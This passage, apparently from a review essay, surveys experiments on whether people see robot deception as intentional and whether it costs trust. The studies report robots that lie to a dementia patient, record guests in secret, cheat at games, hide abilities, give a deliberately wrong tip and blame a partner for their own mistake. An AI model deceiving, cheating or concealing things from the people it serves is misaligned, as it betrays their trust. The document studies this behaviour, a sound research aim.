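In the first story, the care robot tells Maria, the woman with Alzheimer's disease, that her husband will be home soon. It says this because it knows that he died about three years ago and that the truth may distress her. In the second, a traveller called Alex stays in a rented house where a robot housekeeper, which seems able only to clean, is secretly recording video. In the third, a robot that cannot feel anything is carrying a couch with Anita, a colleague at a home goods shop, when it complains that it will be "really sore tomorrow". Anita tells it to stop and asks another worker to help her instead.

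| | Lie to Maria | Secret recording | False complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of deception | External state | Hidden state | Superficial state |
| Participants | 169 | 161 | 166 |
| Said the behaviour was deceptive | 93 | 117 | 92 |
| Were not sure | 38 | 32 | 38 |
| Mean deceptiveness (0 to 100) | 62.4 | 78.3 | 60.4 |
| Mean approval (−100 to +100) | +22.7 | −74.6 | −39.3 |
| Named nobody but the robot as deceptive | 78.6% | 19.9% | 75.3% |
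| Said the robot was only programmed or could not deceive | 14 | 25 | 46 |

People judged whether the robot's behaviour was deceptive separately from whether it was wrong. They rated the lie to Maria and the complaint to Anita as about equally deceptive, but on average they approved of the first and disapproved of the second. Average approval of the lie was mild, but the ratings varied widely, with a standard deviation of 59 points, so many people strongly approved and many objected.

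The reasons participants gave for the robots' behaviour explain some of this. When asked how they would justify the lie to Maria, 98 of the 169 mentioned preventing harm or sparing her feelings, and only ten said nothing could justify it. For the recording, 38 people offered one of the common justifications, such as catching burglars or checking that the robot cleaned properly, while 58 said there was no justification. The complaint fell between the two, and almost everyone who offered a common justification for it said the robot wanted to bond with its colleagues.

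These answers describe the robots as having reasons, which suggests that people found it natural to think of them as acting on purpose. But the question asked for a justification, and, as with Ken, participants used what the researchers had told them about the robot's knowledge or purpose. The story about Maria stated that the truth might bring back painful memories, and the story about the shop stated that the robot talked to workers to form relationships.

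Rosero and colleagues asked whether the robot's behaviour was deceptive, not whether the robot intended to deceive, and people can call something deceptive without thinking it has any intentions. It is hard to compare the 55% who called the lie to Maria deceptive with the 92% who said that Ken the robot lied, because the two questions differ, Maria's robot had a kinder motive, and Rosero and colleagues offered "not sure" as an answer, which more than a fifth of the people who read about Maria chose.

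About a fifth of participants in each group were unsure, and uncertainty was not highest for the false complaint. The researchers had expected it to be, because philosophers disagree about whether a robot that imitates feelings deceives anyone.

Answers that the robot was only following its program, or could not deceive at all, are more informative about intention. Across the three groups, 85 people, or about one in six, gave such an answer. They volunteered this view when asked to justify the robot's behaviour, so others may have shared it without saying so. It was more than three times as common for the robot's complaint to Anita as for its lie to Maria. The complaint was about sore muscles, which may have reminded people that a robot has none, whereas a person could also have given Maria a false answer to a simple question.

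### The owner behind the robot

Participants also explained whether they thought anyone else in the story had been deceptive. Nearly four in five of those who read about Maria named only the robot. Of the 161 who read about the recording, just one in five did so, while 111 named the owner or manager of the house and 16 named the robot's programmer or creator.

About seven times as many people named the owner or manager as named the programmer or creator, so these figures do not support the conclusion of Rosero and colleagues that people traced the deception mainly to the designers. The question's wording, "anyone else", also implied that the robot had deceived somebody. The answers therefore show that people thought a human was a deceiver too, but not that they thought the robot wasn't one or that the human was more to blame.

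The study also can't show whether hidden cameras make people think of owners in a way that lies do not, because each type of deception appeared in only one story and the stories differed in other ways. A cleaning robot has no use for video of a guest, but a landlord might, especially after several recent burglaries in the area. The lie to Maria benefits Maria, so nobody else has an obvious motive. If the story had said that the care company wanted to save money on home visits, many more people might have named the company. If so, participants were considering whose ends the robot serves, which is Danaher's Cyrano question, and the type of deception mattered only because it changed their answer. Rosero and colleagues recognise the problem and recommend using several stories for each type.

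They compare the recording with a real case. While iRobot was testing new software on its Roomba J7 vacuum cleaners in people's homes, the machines took pictures of children and of people using the toilet. Contract workers labelled the pictures for use as training data, and some ended up in social media groups. The households had consented to the recording in their user agreements. The manufacturer wanted these pictures, so someone who asked whose purposes the robot served would have thought of iRobot.

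People who recognise that a robot was programmed do not always accuse whoever programmed it of deception. Among the participants who described the robot as programmed, 43% of those who read about Maria and 62% of those who read about the couch named no human deceiver. Rosero and colleagues connect this to Gratch and Fast's research on "indirect action", in which someone who acts through an intermediary receives less blame than someone who acts in person. Kneer similarly worries that if people are willing to blame a robot for lying, a company that uses robots for dishonest marketing may receive less blame than it deserves.

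Some evidence suggests that this protection weakens when the harm is serious. In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) gave 513 people a story about Jarvis, who manages a farm's potato fields and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis was a human employee, a company or a robot, and either knew about the pollution or did not. Either heavy rain diluted the fertiliser and nobody was hurt, or a dry season followed and many local people became seriously ill. When people became ill, participants blamed the robot less than the human or the company. They also tended to blame the robot less when people became ill than when nobody was hurt, but this difference was only just significant when the robot knew about the pollution and was not significant when it did not know.

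Stuart and Kneer suggest that when real harm occurs, people want to find a human who can answer for it, and so they play down the robot's guilt. Nobody in Kneer's hotel story suffers more than a short delay. If a guest had lost his job because he could not reach the manager, he might have cared less about the robot's intentions and more about who had installed it. The fertiliser story involves no deception, though, so applying this explanation to lies is a guess.

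It is also a guess about trust, because neither Kneer nor Rosero and colleagues measured it. People who strongly disapprove of a secret recording may lose trust in that robot, in all robots or only in that landlord.

### What people assume when nobody tells them

Other researchers have examined whether people attribute mental states to robots when the text doesn't already do so. In *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?*, Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues (2019) devised the InStance test, which has 34 sets of three photographs showing a childlike humanoid robot called iCub in everyday scenes. Each set has a slider below it, with an explanation based on the robot's mechanics or design at one end and one based on its thoughts and wishes at the other. In an example that Schellen and Wykowska describe, iCub receives three coins and looks at them, and the two explanations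 are that it is counting and that it "thinks it deserves more". The researchers convert the slider's position to a score from 0 (completely mechanical) to 100 (completely mental).

The average score among 106 Italian speakers was 40.73, slightly towards the mechanical end. Of the 89 who had no familiarity with robots, 62 averaged below 50 and 27 averaged above it, though the mean for those 27 was only 58. Age, gender and education made no measurable difference. Average scores varied widely by scene, from 10 for the most mechanical to 78 for the most mental. Individual answers tended towards one end of the slider or the other, which suggests that people switched between two ways of explaining the robot instead of settling on one view of what it was.

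Unlike Kneer's participants, these people could choose an explanation that didn't involve a mind, and they usually did. But the test has several weaknesses as evidence about lying. The photographs show iCub grasping, pointing, looking and moving its head, and a person may think that a robot reaches for a cup mechanically but lies on purpose. Some of the explanations are also hard to classify. Counting coins, for example, is supposed to be the mechanical option, but people count with their minds.

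The study also lacks a valid human score to compare with the robot's, although Kneer cites it as showing that people adopt the intentional stance towards robots less than towards humans. Marchesi and colleagues tried a version with a human, but did not regard it as a proper control because participants found it strange to explain a person's behaviour by the calibration of motors. They also describe an earlier experiment by Thellman and colleagues that made a more natural comparison. Participants judged acts such as baking a fantastic cake or burning one, performed by a person or a humanoid robot. They explained both agents' acts by mental causes to a similar degree, but were less confident about the robot.

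In *The Intentional Stance Test-2*, Spatola, Marchesi and Wykowska (2021) developed the method in two further studies and found that the new version had a reliable structure, but it still relies on photographs. Schellen and Wykowska point out that such surveys record what people think about a robot's behaviour from a distance, which may differ from how they react to a robot in front of them.

*Intentionality bias* is psychologists' term for the tendency to see ambiguous acts as intended. In the doctoral dissertation *Intentionality Attribution to Social Robots*, Zerka (2023) adapted a test of this bias for robots. Participants judged behaviour that could have been accidental, performed by humans or by robots that looked more or less human. Some had to answer under time pressure, which was intended to strengthen the bias. The bias was at least as strong for robots as for humans.

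This may be compatible with the results from the InStance test, although people who lean towards mechanical explanations of robots might be expected to see less intention in a robot's accidents than in a person's. Zerka's explanation is that people think of a robot as a "deliberate, programmed machine". Someone who sees a robot waiter knock over a glass may assume that it was programmed to move its arm that way, whereas they could put a human waiter's accident down to tiredness or distraction. They could then explain the robot mechanically and still say that it acted on purpose, meaning "by design".

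This matters for any experiment that asks whether a robot did something deliberately. If the woman in the cup game says the wrong tip was deliberate, she might mean that the robot wanted her to lose or that a programmer had arranged it. Only the first meaning credits the robot with an intention of its own, and a simple "yes" doesn't show which she meant. Asking whose idea it was would help. People also don't show the bias in every situation, since those who receive false information from a robot tend to assume a system error unless someone tells them that the robot lied.

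The way researchers ask also affects how much of a mind people seem to see in a robot. Jaime Banks gave people standard psychological tests of the ability to work out what others think, including one about white lies and one about false beliefs, with robots as the characters. According to Stuart and Kneer, people attributed mental states to robots and humans equally when the two behaved alike and gave the same social cues. Yet when Banks asked directly whether a robot had a mind, about 60% said no. People can evidently follow a story about what a robot believes without concluding that it has a mind. Kneer's method falls between these two, because Kneer asked directly about one mental state, intention, but not about minds in general.

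People also seem to attribute beliefs to robots more readily than desires. Stuart and Kneer describe research by de Graaf and Malle in which people explained surprising behaviour by robots and humans in terms of beliefs and reasons, but mentioned wants and needs less often for robots. If so, people are most likely to hesitate to attribute to a robot the wish that the hearer believe the false statement. Ken's story made that wish easy to attribute, because his manager did not want to be disturbed.

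A robot's manner can change these judgements too. Cucciniello, Sangiovanni and colleagues (2023), in *Mind Perception in HRI*, showed 146 people videos of a humanoid robot, Pepper, giving a man a cognitive test in two of three styles: friendly, neutral or authoritarian. Of the 43 people who compared the authoritarian robot with the neutral one, 33 chose the authoritarian one as better reflecting the capacity for consciousness. But they had to choose one, so anyone who thought neither was conscious still added to one robot's total.

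### Figures of speech

Clark and Fischer's objection that people are speaking metaphorically when they credit a gadget with a mind could apply to much of this evidence. People say that a printer hates them without meaning it literally. Similarly, a participant who says that Ken the robot intended to deceive the guest might mean only that it behaved like someone who intended to.

Stuart and Kneer used their fertiliser story to test whether people speak of a robot's knowledge only figuratively. After answering the main questions, participants saw the story again and rated their agreement, from 1 to 7, with four statements: that Jarvis knew he would pollute the groundwater, that he "knew" it (in scare quotes), that he had information that he would, and that he was aware that he would. If people are speaking figuratively, they should prefer the scare quotes or "had information" when Jarvis is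 a robot, and accept plain "knew" when he is human.

Participants' relative agreement with the four wordings did not differ significantly between the human, the company and the robot. Stuart and Kneer conclude that people really attribute knowledge to robots.

The experiment does not fully support Kneer's summary that most participants refused to downgrade their answers. Participants could agree with all four wordings, and someone who rated both "knew" and the scare-quoted version a 6 had not refused either one. The conclusion also depends on failing to find a difference, which is weaker evidence than finding one. Only 181 participants read about a robot, and in some of their versions the robot knew nothing about the pollution.

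A bigger problem is that the story said "Jarvis knows this" in the versions where he knew. Participants who agreed that Jarvis knew may have been reporting what the text said, much as a reader of a fable will agree that the fox wanted the grapes. Kneer's hotel story has the same weakness, but here it affects the word being tested.

The test also covered knowledge, not intention. The closest question to one about intention was whether Jarvis wanted to pollute the groundwater. On average, participants disagreed that he did, whether he was a human, a company or a robot, and they were right, because he wanted a bigger harvest. A better test of the objection would tell participants only what the robot said and what was true, then have them choose whether the robot meant to mislead the guest, acted as if it meant to, or was programmed to by someone.

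Another finding suggests that people are selective about using mental words for machines. Kneer reports that in his research with Mikalonytė, people accepted that a painting made by an artificial agent could be art but were unwilling to say that the agent wanted to paint it or did so intentionally. If people spoke of a machine's intentions only as a figure of speech, they should have done so as readily for painting as for lying. People may be readier to see intention where there is something to blame. The stories about painting may also have said less about what the machine was thinking, which could explain the difference.

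### The effect of chatbots

Kneer published experiments in 2021, both alone and with Stuart, before ChatGPT made conversation with a machine ordinary. Participants who imagined a talking robot receptionist then probably relied on films and voice assistants. Kneer asked for replications with other stories and with physical robots, but no direct replication of the hotel experiment seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. Rosero and colleagues' study is more recent, but it used different stories, questions and answer options, so a difference between its results and Kneer's cannot show that opinions have shifted.

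There is also no good evidence on the effect of familiarity. In the InStance study, people who knew something about robots scored 36.69 on average, and those who did not scored 41.50. The difference was not significant, and the first group had only 17 people. They were also familiar with robots in particular, so the result may not apply to people who have talked to a chatbot every day for a year.

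Experience with chatbots could push people's judgements either way. People who have seen a chatbot invent a book title may assume that a robot receptionist has made the same kind of unintentional mistake, while those who have watched one plan a trip and adjust it to their budget may find it easy to believe that the receptionist planned what to say. Repeating Kneer's experiment and asking participants how often they use chatbots would be an easy way to find out, particularly if one version left out what Ken thinks.

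## What makes wrong advice or unfair play look deliberate?

People who read a story about a robot can learn from the text what the robot knew, but people who play against one have to judge this from its behaviour. Most of the evidence on how they do so comes from games, which have clear rules, small losses and an obvious winner.

### The changed hand

In *No fair!!* (2010), Elaine Short, Justin Hart, Michelle Vu and Brian Scassellati had 73 university students play rock-paper-scissors against a humanoid robot called Nico. Esposito and colleagues summarise the experiment's three versions. In one, the robot played fairly and announced every result correctly. In another, it sometimes announced a loss as a win. In the third, it saw the player's hand, changed its own losing gesture to the winning one, and claimed the round.

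Both kinds of cheating cost the player a round, but players described them differently. When the robot changed its hand, they called it cheating and used active verbs, which imply that the robot had a will. When it made a false announcement, they usually called it a mistake and used passive verbs. Admoni and Scassellati (2012), in *A Multi-Category Theory of Intention*, add that players who heard false announcements tended to say the robot was broken and to think it less intelligent. Even so, according to Terada and Ito (2011), in *HAI for Deceiving People*, players attributed more mental states to the robot in both cheating versions than in the fair one.

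The two kinds of cheating differ in how easily an error could explain them, so comparing them does not by itself show that people see intent more readily in actions than in words. If the robot showed rock and its camera mistook the player's paper for scissors, it would announce a false result without any further fault. To explain the changed hand, an error would have to move the hand after the player had shown hers, in a round the robot was losing, and stop it at the winning gesture. A random change from a losing gesture would produce a tie half the time. The changed hand therefore suggests more strongly than the false announcement that the robot knew it had lost.

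Researchers could separate the two explanations by having a robot cheat in words while showing that it had seen the hands correctly. The robot might judge paper against rock correctly several times, then say "You have paper and I have rock, so I win." If players still called this a mistake, the movement itself would seem to matter.

The result is also odd given the definition of lying. The robot changed its hand in full view, so it hid nothing, and its claim to have won matched the gestures shown. The false announcement was closer to a lie, yet players tended to excuse it.

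People also associated false announcements with faults in a later game. Marynel Vázquez and colleagues (2011) had 24 students play whack-a-mole while a robot announced the winners. In some rounds, the robot secretly gave the win to whoever had lost most often among the players who had responded quickly enough. Players struggled to tell this from honest refereeing, and those who were more suspicious also tended to agree that the robot was malfunctioning. The robot had nothing to gain from these announcements, which may have made it harder for players to imagine that they were deliberate.

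### Cheating to win and cheating to lose

In 2015, Litoiu, Ullman, Kim and Scassellati tested whether it matters who gains. Their robot also changed its hand in rock-paper-scissors, but with varying effects on the score. *Perceived Agency of a Social Norm Violating Robot* (Yasuda, Doheny and colleagues, 2020) lists the four versions: the robot cheated to win, cheated to lose, turned a win into a tie, or turned a loss into a tie. Players were more likely to treat the robot as an agent when it cheated to win than in any other version, both during the game and afterwards. The research team went further in its report to the US National Science Foundation (reproduced on the grants website Grantome), stating that people do not attribute agency to a robot that throws a match.

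This is the best evidence that people interpret a robot's behaviour differently depending on whether the robot seems to benefit from it, because all four robots moved a hand when they should have kept it still, and a robot that gives up a win is at least as surprising as one that takes a win unfairly. Litoiu and colleagues concluded that people have a "cheating detector", a specialised ability that evolved to protect them from exploitation.

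But in rock-paper-scissors, a win for the robot is always a loss for the player. Yasuda and colleagues point out that people tend to attribute bad outcomes to outside agents, so players may have reacted to their own loss and not to the robot's gain. The target-collecting game that Khavas and colleagues planned could help separate the two, because its red circles lose the team points without benefiting the robot, while its pink triangles lose the team points and benefit the robot.

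Cheating to turn a loss into a tie is also hard to fit into either explanation. The robot gained by it and the player lost a win she had earned, but players saw the robot as less of an agent than when it cheated to win. Perhaps a tie seemed too fair for players to look for someone to blame.

Yasuda and colleagues tested a third explanation, that any breach of social rules makes a robot seem to have a mind. They divided 80 people into four groups of 20 and had each person play 30 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against NAO, a small humanoid robot that a hidden experimenter controlled. The first two times the robot lost between rounds 11 and 20, it responded differently in each group. It changed its hand to win, swore, told the player "you still suck at this game", or said that it needed to stretch its hand and then did so.

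All three breaches provoked strong reactions. Swearing and insults mostly amused players, while cheating produced more anger, confusion and surprise. Players who faced the cheating robot spoke 35% of all their words in the two rounds where it cheated. The figure was 15% for the insulting robot, 10% for the swearing one and 7% for the one that stretched its hand. This may be partly because players can dispute the result of a round when the robot cheats, whereas an insult from a robot doesn't require an answer.

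The written answers after the game are more useful. Players the robot had cheated were significantly more likely than those who saw it stretch to describe it as an agent and to credit it with beliefs, intentions or desires. One wrote that it had "rigged the game in his own favor". Swearing and insults did not differ significantly from stretching, but they did not differ significantly from cheating either. With 20 people per group, the experiment shows that cheating makes a robot seem more like an agent, but not that other misbehaviour has no such effect. The swearing and insulting robots also repeated the same line, which may have made them seem more mechanical.

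The impression can last, since players still described the robot as an agent after it had played normally for the final ten rounds. Admoni and Scassellati mention anecdotal evidence from their laboratory that this kind of attribution is hard to remove.

### Cheating robots and cheating people

*Smart Human, Smarter Robot* (Ullman, Leite and colleagues, 2014) compared a robot with a person who cheated in the same way. The researchers recruited 200 people online and analysed the answers of 179. Each participant watched two videos of the board game Battleship, in which players call out shots at ships they cannot see. One player, called Kevin, was a person for 87 participants and a NAO robot for the other 92. In one video Kevin played fairly, and in the other he moved a ship out of the line of fire and called the shot a miss. Participants rated him from 1 to 7 after each video.

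| Mean rating | Human, honest | Human, cheating | Robot, honest | Robot, cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | 5.38 | 1.88 | 5.63 | 2.36 |
| Intelligence | 4.68 | 4.48 | 4.95 | 5.22 |
| Intentionality | 5.02 | 5.81 | 4.91 | 5.29 |

Cheating made the robot seem slightly more intelligent and the human slightly less so. Ullman and colleagues suggest that participants expected less of a robot than of an adult, so the same trick seemed clever when the robot did it and stupid when the human did. If they are right, the effect may fade as people get used to capable robots.

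Cheating also raised the intentionality ratings, by 0.79 points for the human and 0.38 for the robot, but the difference between these increases was not significant (p = .09). The ratings are also hard to interpret because participants rated Kevin's "intentionality" without any mention of cheating. Honest players also place their pieces intentionally, so they already scored about 5 out of 7, which left little room for an increase. Ullman and colleagues acknowledge that the item may have confused people.

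Trustworthiness fell by 3.50 points for the human and 3.27 for the robot, which was not a significant difference. A large drop was almost inevitable, because the score combined ratings of trustworthiness, honesty and fairness, and participants had just watched Kevin break a rule they had read beforehand. Nobody had cheated the participants themselves, and they had no reason to wonder whether moving the ship was an accident.

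### Surprise

Terada and Ito offer a theory of why strange behaviour makes people think about intentions. People normally understand a machine through the regular way it works. When it surprises them, they realise that their understanding has failed. They may decide that they misunderstood how it works or that it has broken down. If neither explains what happened, they look for an intention. Terada and Ito compare this to a customer who pays for goods that never arrive. She may suspect fraud, but she may also suspect a fault in the delivery system.

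Terada and Ito (2011), in *Can Humans Be Deceived by a Robot?*, tested the effect of surprise by having 20 participants play a Japanese children's game with a robot. The game, Darumasan ga Koronda, resembles Grandmother's Footsteps. One player faces away and chants while the others creep closer, and they must freeze when the chanter turns round. The robot at first chanted and moved slowly, so that people would think it could go no faster, and then suddenly sped up. Terada and Ito report that this unexpected change gave people the impression of being deceived. According to Esposito and colleagues' review, participants felt more outwitted and found the robot's motion less predictable.

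In Danaher's terms, this is hidden state deception, because the robot concealed an ability it had. People probably didn't put it down to a fault because faults usually make machines worse at their tasks, and this robot got better just when speed would help it win. But a sample of 20 is small, and people can say a chess program outwitted them without thinking it has intentions.

A robot's surprising behavior can arouse suspicion even when the robot has taken nothing. *Too good to be true* (2024) is about people who turn down free gifts from robots because they infer bad intentions. It calls the hidden drawbacks these people imagine "phantom costs" and links them to a lack of information about why someone is making the offer. When a robot doesn't explain a gift or a wrong tip, people have to guess its motive.

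### Nine good tips and one bad one

In *Scammed By Robots*, Heimann Saadon, Megidish and Erel (2025) combined several possible signs of intent in one experiment, which produced a strong sense of betrayal. Their robots looked like desk lamps and could not speak. The 48 participants, whose average age was 23, played ten rounds of "Find the Lady" on a tablet, trying to pick the ace from three shuffled cards. They started with two chocolate coins and bet one each round, winning another if they were right.

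One robot, the Dealer, played against the participant and moved from side to side as the cards shuffled. The other, the Advisor, leaned towards the tablet as if watching, then used a small plastic arm to press one of three buttons and recommend a card. The researcher told participants they could ignore its advice, then left the room and operated both robots from outside. When a participant won, the Advisor bobbed up and down cheerfully and the Dealer sank. When a participant ignored the advice and lost, the Dealer bobbed and the Advisor sank.

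The Advisor was right in each of the first nine rounds. In the tenth, participants played double or nothing with everything they had won. For 24 of them, the Advisor was right again. For the other 24, it recommended the wrong card and they lost all their coins, after which the two robots turned towards each other and celebrated in unison. (Every participant received ten chocolate coins at the end.)

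The researchers asked open questions, such as what people thought of the robots. They avoided asking whether the robots had worked together against the player, so that participants could interpret the bad tip as an error. In the group that lost, 18 of the 24 participants brought up the robots' intentions. Sixteen of them described deliberate deception and two described a mistake. One participant said "it was their plan all along", and another said, "They set me up." Nobody in the other group mentioned the robots' intentions.

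This result fills a gap in the vignette evidence, because nobody had told these participants what the Advisor knew or wanted. Two thirds of the group still said, unprompted, that it had tricked them. They also attributed a fairly complex plan to it. A robot needs only a goal and a view of the player's hand to cheat at rock-paper-scissors, but giving nine good tips and then a bad one makes sense as a plan only if the Advisor expected the player to trust it by then.

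A calculation shows how the timing and the celebration could have persuaded people that the robot was scheming. Suppose a player initially thinks a faulty robot is twenty times as likely as a scheming one. If a random fault causes one bad tip in ten rounds, the tip has a one in ten chance of coming in the last round, while a robot that wanted all the coins would always wait until then. The timing therefore makes a scheme ten times as likely relative to a fault, so the odds against a scheme are now only 2 to 1. If the player also thinks a schemer is eight times as likely as a faulty robot to celebrate with the Dealer, the odds become 4 to 1 in favour of a scheme. These figures are invented, and people probably don't calculate like this, but the example shows how two cues can be convincing together when one alone would not be.

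The experiment can't show which cues made the bad tip look deliberate. The comparison robot never made an error, so its group received no bad tip, kept their coins and saw no joint celebration. Testing the effect of the celebration required a third group, in which the Advisor gave the same bad tip in the last round and then sank in disappointment, a gesture the robots already had. If most people in that group had called the tip a mistake, the celebration would have been responsible for much of the accusation.

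The Advisor's cheerfulness was ambiguous, too. It had bobbed up and down when the participant won earlier rounds, so it could have done the same in the final round because it misread the cards and registered another win. That error would not explain why it turned to the Dealer and moved in time with it, so the coordination may have mattered more than the show of pleasure. Among participants who talked about whose side the Advisor was on, 14 of 18 in the group that lost said the Dealer's, compared with 3 of 13 in the other group.

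### From one robot to robots in general

After the game, participants arranged three circles on a screen to show how close they and the two robots were to one another. They also rated the Advisor's warmth and competence and completed a questionnaire on negative attitudes to robots in general. The group that lost gave more negative answers on every measure and placed the two robots closer together. The table's last two columns are calculated from the published *t* values, with 24 people in each group.

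| Measure | *t* | Published *p* | Two-sided *p* | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness of the two robots | 1.9 | .05 | .06 | 0.5 |
| Advisor's warmth | 1.8 | .05 | .08 | 0.5 |
| Advisor's competence | 2.23 | .02 | .03 | 0.6 |
| Negative attitudes to interacting with robots | 3.7 | < .001 | < .001 | 1.1 |
| Negative attitudes to robots' social influence | 3.6 | < .001 | < .001 | 1.0 |
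| Negative attitudes to emotions in interactions with robots | 2.1 | .03 | .04 | 0.6 |

The results for closeness and warmth miss the conventional .05 threshold under the usual two-sided test, which allows for a difference in either direction. One-sided tests would give about .03 and .04, which don't match the published values either. The evidence that participants saw the robots as partners therefore depends mainly on the interviews, while the effects on competence and general attitudes are better supported.

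The lower competence rating seems to conflict with Ullman and colleagues' finding that a cheating robot looked more intelligent. Heimann Saadon and colleagues suggest that people felt too betrayed to recognise anything good in the Advisor. A simpler possibility is that people rated the Advisor lower because it had been wrong once, while the robot in the other group had never been wrong. But people who believed it gave the bad tip on purpose had no reason to doubt its skill at finding the ace, so anger probably contributed to the lower rating.

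Two of the three effects on attitudes to robots in general were larger than the effects on ratings of the Advisor. In the interviews, 15 of the 20 people in the losing group who discussed robots in general were negative about them, compared with 1 of 22 in the other group. One participant said, "Next time interacting with robots I'll keep in mind that I might get played."

Heimann Saadon and colleagues attribute this to the intensity of the experience, because the robots excluded the participant and violated an expectation that robots help people. But at least part of the difference may have come from the comparison group becoming more positive about robots. That group's robot gave ten correct tips in a row, and one participant said that they might now trust robots a little more. The researchers had checked beforehand that the groups had similar attitudes, but they used a different questionnaire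 after the game, so they can't tell how much of the gap came from one group becoming more negative and how much from the other becoming more positive.

The effect may also have been short-lived, because participants answered while still upset. Heimann Saadon and colleagues acknowledge this and add that interviewers' expectations or participants' wish to be helpful may have influenced the answers. Nobody asked participants whether they now trusted the researchers less. Someone who blamed the researchers for what the lamps did might have become warier of psychology experiments than of robots.

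### Which cues researchers have tested separately

Mutlu and colleagues (2009) provide a good example, from outside deception research, of how to isolate a cue. They had people play a guessing game with either a very humanlike android or a more stylised robot, and designed a glance that "leaked" what the robot had in mind. People did better when the robot gave the glance. The researchers inferred that players had attributed mental states to the robot, though players could also have learned to use the glance as a clue without thinking about the robot's mind.

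Experiments on cheating and bad advice have rarely managed to change one thing at a time.

| Possible cue to intent | Closest test | What changed along with it |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit to the robot | Litoiu and colleagues | The player's own result |
| Physical action instead of words | Short and colleagues | Whether the robot seemed to know it had lost |
| Sudden show of ability | Terada and Ito | How predictable the robot was |
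| Error when the stakes are highest | Heimann Saadon and colleagues | The loss, the celebration and the coordination |
| Visible pleasure at the player's loss | Heimann Saadon and colleagues | The error, its timing and the coordination |
| Coordination with another robot | Heimann Saadon and colleagues | The error, its timing and the pleasure |

The strongest evidence is that a robot's behavior looks deliberate when the robot benefits from it, because Litoiu and colleagues kept the movement the same and changed only its effect on the score. The evidence for timing, pleasure and coordination comes from one experiment that did not separate their effects.

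The same behaviour may also look deliberate to one person and accidental to another. *Too good to be true* cites research by Roselli and colleagues in which psychotherapists and others whose work requires them to think about people's minds attributed intentions to robots more often than roboticists did. Most of the live experiments recruited students or other people around a university, so they provide little evidence of how a nursing home resident or a warehouse worker would interpret the same bad advice.

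The lamp experiment would be fairly easy to extend to eight versions, in which the Advisor gives its one bad tip in the fifth or tenth round, then celebrates or sinks, and either turns to the Dealer or ignores it. Because each comparison would be between one half of the participants and the other, about 130 people would give a good chance of detecting an average effect of half a standard deviation for each cue. The stakes would have to be the same in both rounds, or researchers again couldn't tell whether an effect came from the timing of the error or the size of the loss.

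## Does a robot that deceives lose people's trust?

A robot that deceives people usually loses their trust, at least for the length of an experiment. The broadest review of the evidence is by Esposito and colleagues, who searched two databases of scientific papers in early 2024. From 439 records, they kept 16 studies, published between 2010 and 2023, with 2,663 participants in total. In each study, researchers programmed a robot to deceive people and measured the effect on them.

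The total number of participants makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because 1,565 of them came from a single online study by Rosero. That study mainly tested whether a robot that has broken a norm keeps more moral trust if it justifies itself by describing its mental states, such as what it wanted. The other 15 studies had 1,098 participants, an average of about 73 each.

Esposito and colleagues did not combine the results into one average effect (a meta-analysis) because the 16 studies measured too many different things. Only eight measured trust, and those eight used at least seven methods.

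| What the robot did | People | Measure of trust | Effect on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave some wrong hints in a memory game | 37 | Hints accepted, ratings of reliability and faith | Lower |
| Blamed a participant for its own mistake | 14 | Tokens in a trust game, ratings | Lower |
| Reached for one bottle as if going for another | 12 | Rating of trustworthiness | Lower |
| Moved along misleading paths in a game | 60 | Ratings written for the study | Lower |
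| Lied about police during a simulated drive | 361 | Trust questionnaire | Lower |
| Secretly shared out the wins in whack-a-mole | 24 | Ratings of honesty and reliability | Depended on the order of events |
| Professed feelings or tastes while coaching exercise | 121 | Ratings of credibility | Higher |
| Cited its mental states to justify breaking a norm | 1,565 | Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust | Justifications softened the loss |

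Trust fell in all five experiments where the robot misled people about a fact or about where it was heading. The effects were more mixed for the referee, which was meant to keep a game close, and the exercise coach, which was meant to motivate people. People found the coach more credible than the robots it was compared with, but it was also the only one that made friendly conversation, which may explain the difference.

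The review also leaves out some relevant work. Its search used the word "deception", and the rock-paper-scissors experiments by Litoiu and by Yasuda, which are about cheating, are not among the 16.

### A helper that gives wrong hints

The memory game most resembles the choice between two cups, because the player has to decide whether to take a robot's advice about something hidden. Rossi, Esposito and colleagues (2023), in *ERROR*, describe how 37 people aged 18 to 59 looked for matching cards with a robot's help. The robot tracked which cards the player had turned over, how often and when, and used this to estimate what the player believed and suggest where to look next. It helped 20 players honestly, while one in five of its suggestions to the other 17 was wrong. The researchers kept the share low because they thought a robot that was always wrong would never gain any trust to lose.

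Players accepted fewer suggestions as the number of wrong ones rose (Kendall's tau = −0.483, p < .001). A tau of this size means that in roughly three out of four pairs of players, the one who received more wrong suggestions also accepted fewer suggestions. If wrong suggestions and acceptance were unrelated, this would be true of about half the pairs.

Players with the deceptive robot also rated it as less reliable (*t* = 2.701, p = .011) and had less faith that it would succeed in untested situations (*t* = 2.071, p = .046). The differences work out to about 0.9 and 0.7 standard deviations. Both are large, but the groups were so small that the true value of the second could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 1.3.

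The drop in accepted suggestions is harder to interpret than the ratings. A player who remembers that the tiger is in the top corner will ignore a suggestion to look for it elsewhere, however much she trusts the robot. Some refusals may therefore reflect good memory rather than distrust. Counting only the correct suggestions would settle this, because players who rejected good advice more often after getting some bad advice would have become warier.

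Rossi and colleagues also report that not all participants recognised an intention to deceive them. They do not say how many did, so we can't tell whether only those who felt deceived lost trust. The two ratings that fell both measure performance trust, so they don't show whether anyone thought the robot was dishonest.

### A robot that blames its partner

Luc Wijnen, Joost Coenen and Beata Grzyb (2017) tested something closer to a moral offence. According to Esposito and colleagues, their robot made a mistake while working with a participant, denied it, and blamed the participant. Afterwards, the 14 participants, aged 18 to 30, gave the robot significantly fewer tokens in a trust game. They also rated it as less trustworthy, friendly, kind and responsible, but their ratings of its intelligence and human likeness did not change significantly.

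One would expect this pattern if people had lost moral trust but kept most of their confidence in the robot's ability. In the memory game, the researchers asked only about ability. But with 14 people, ratings of intelligence could have dropped a fair amount without the change being statistically significant.

The robot also may not have deceived anyone. A participant who knows she did her part correctly will not believe a robot that says she didn't. The robot lied, if lying requires only saying something the speaker believes is false, but she may have been more insulted than misled. The possible insult makes the number of tokens she gives the robot hard to interpret. If she gives it two instead of six, she may expect it to keep them, or she may not want to be generous to a machine that has just accused her unfairly.

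### Movements that hide their goal

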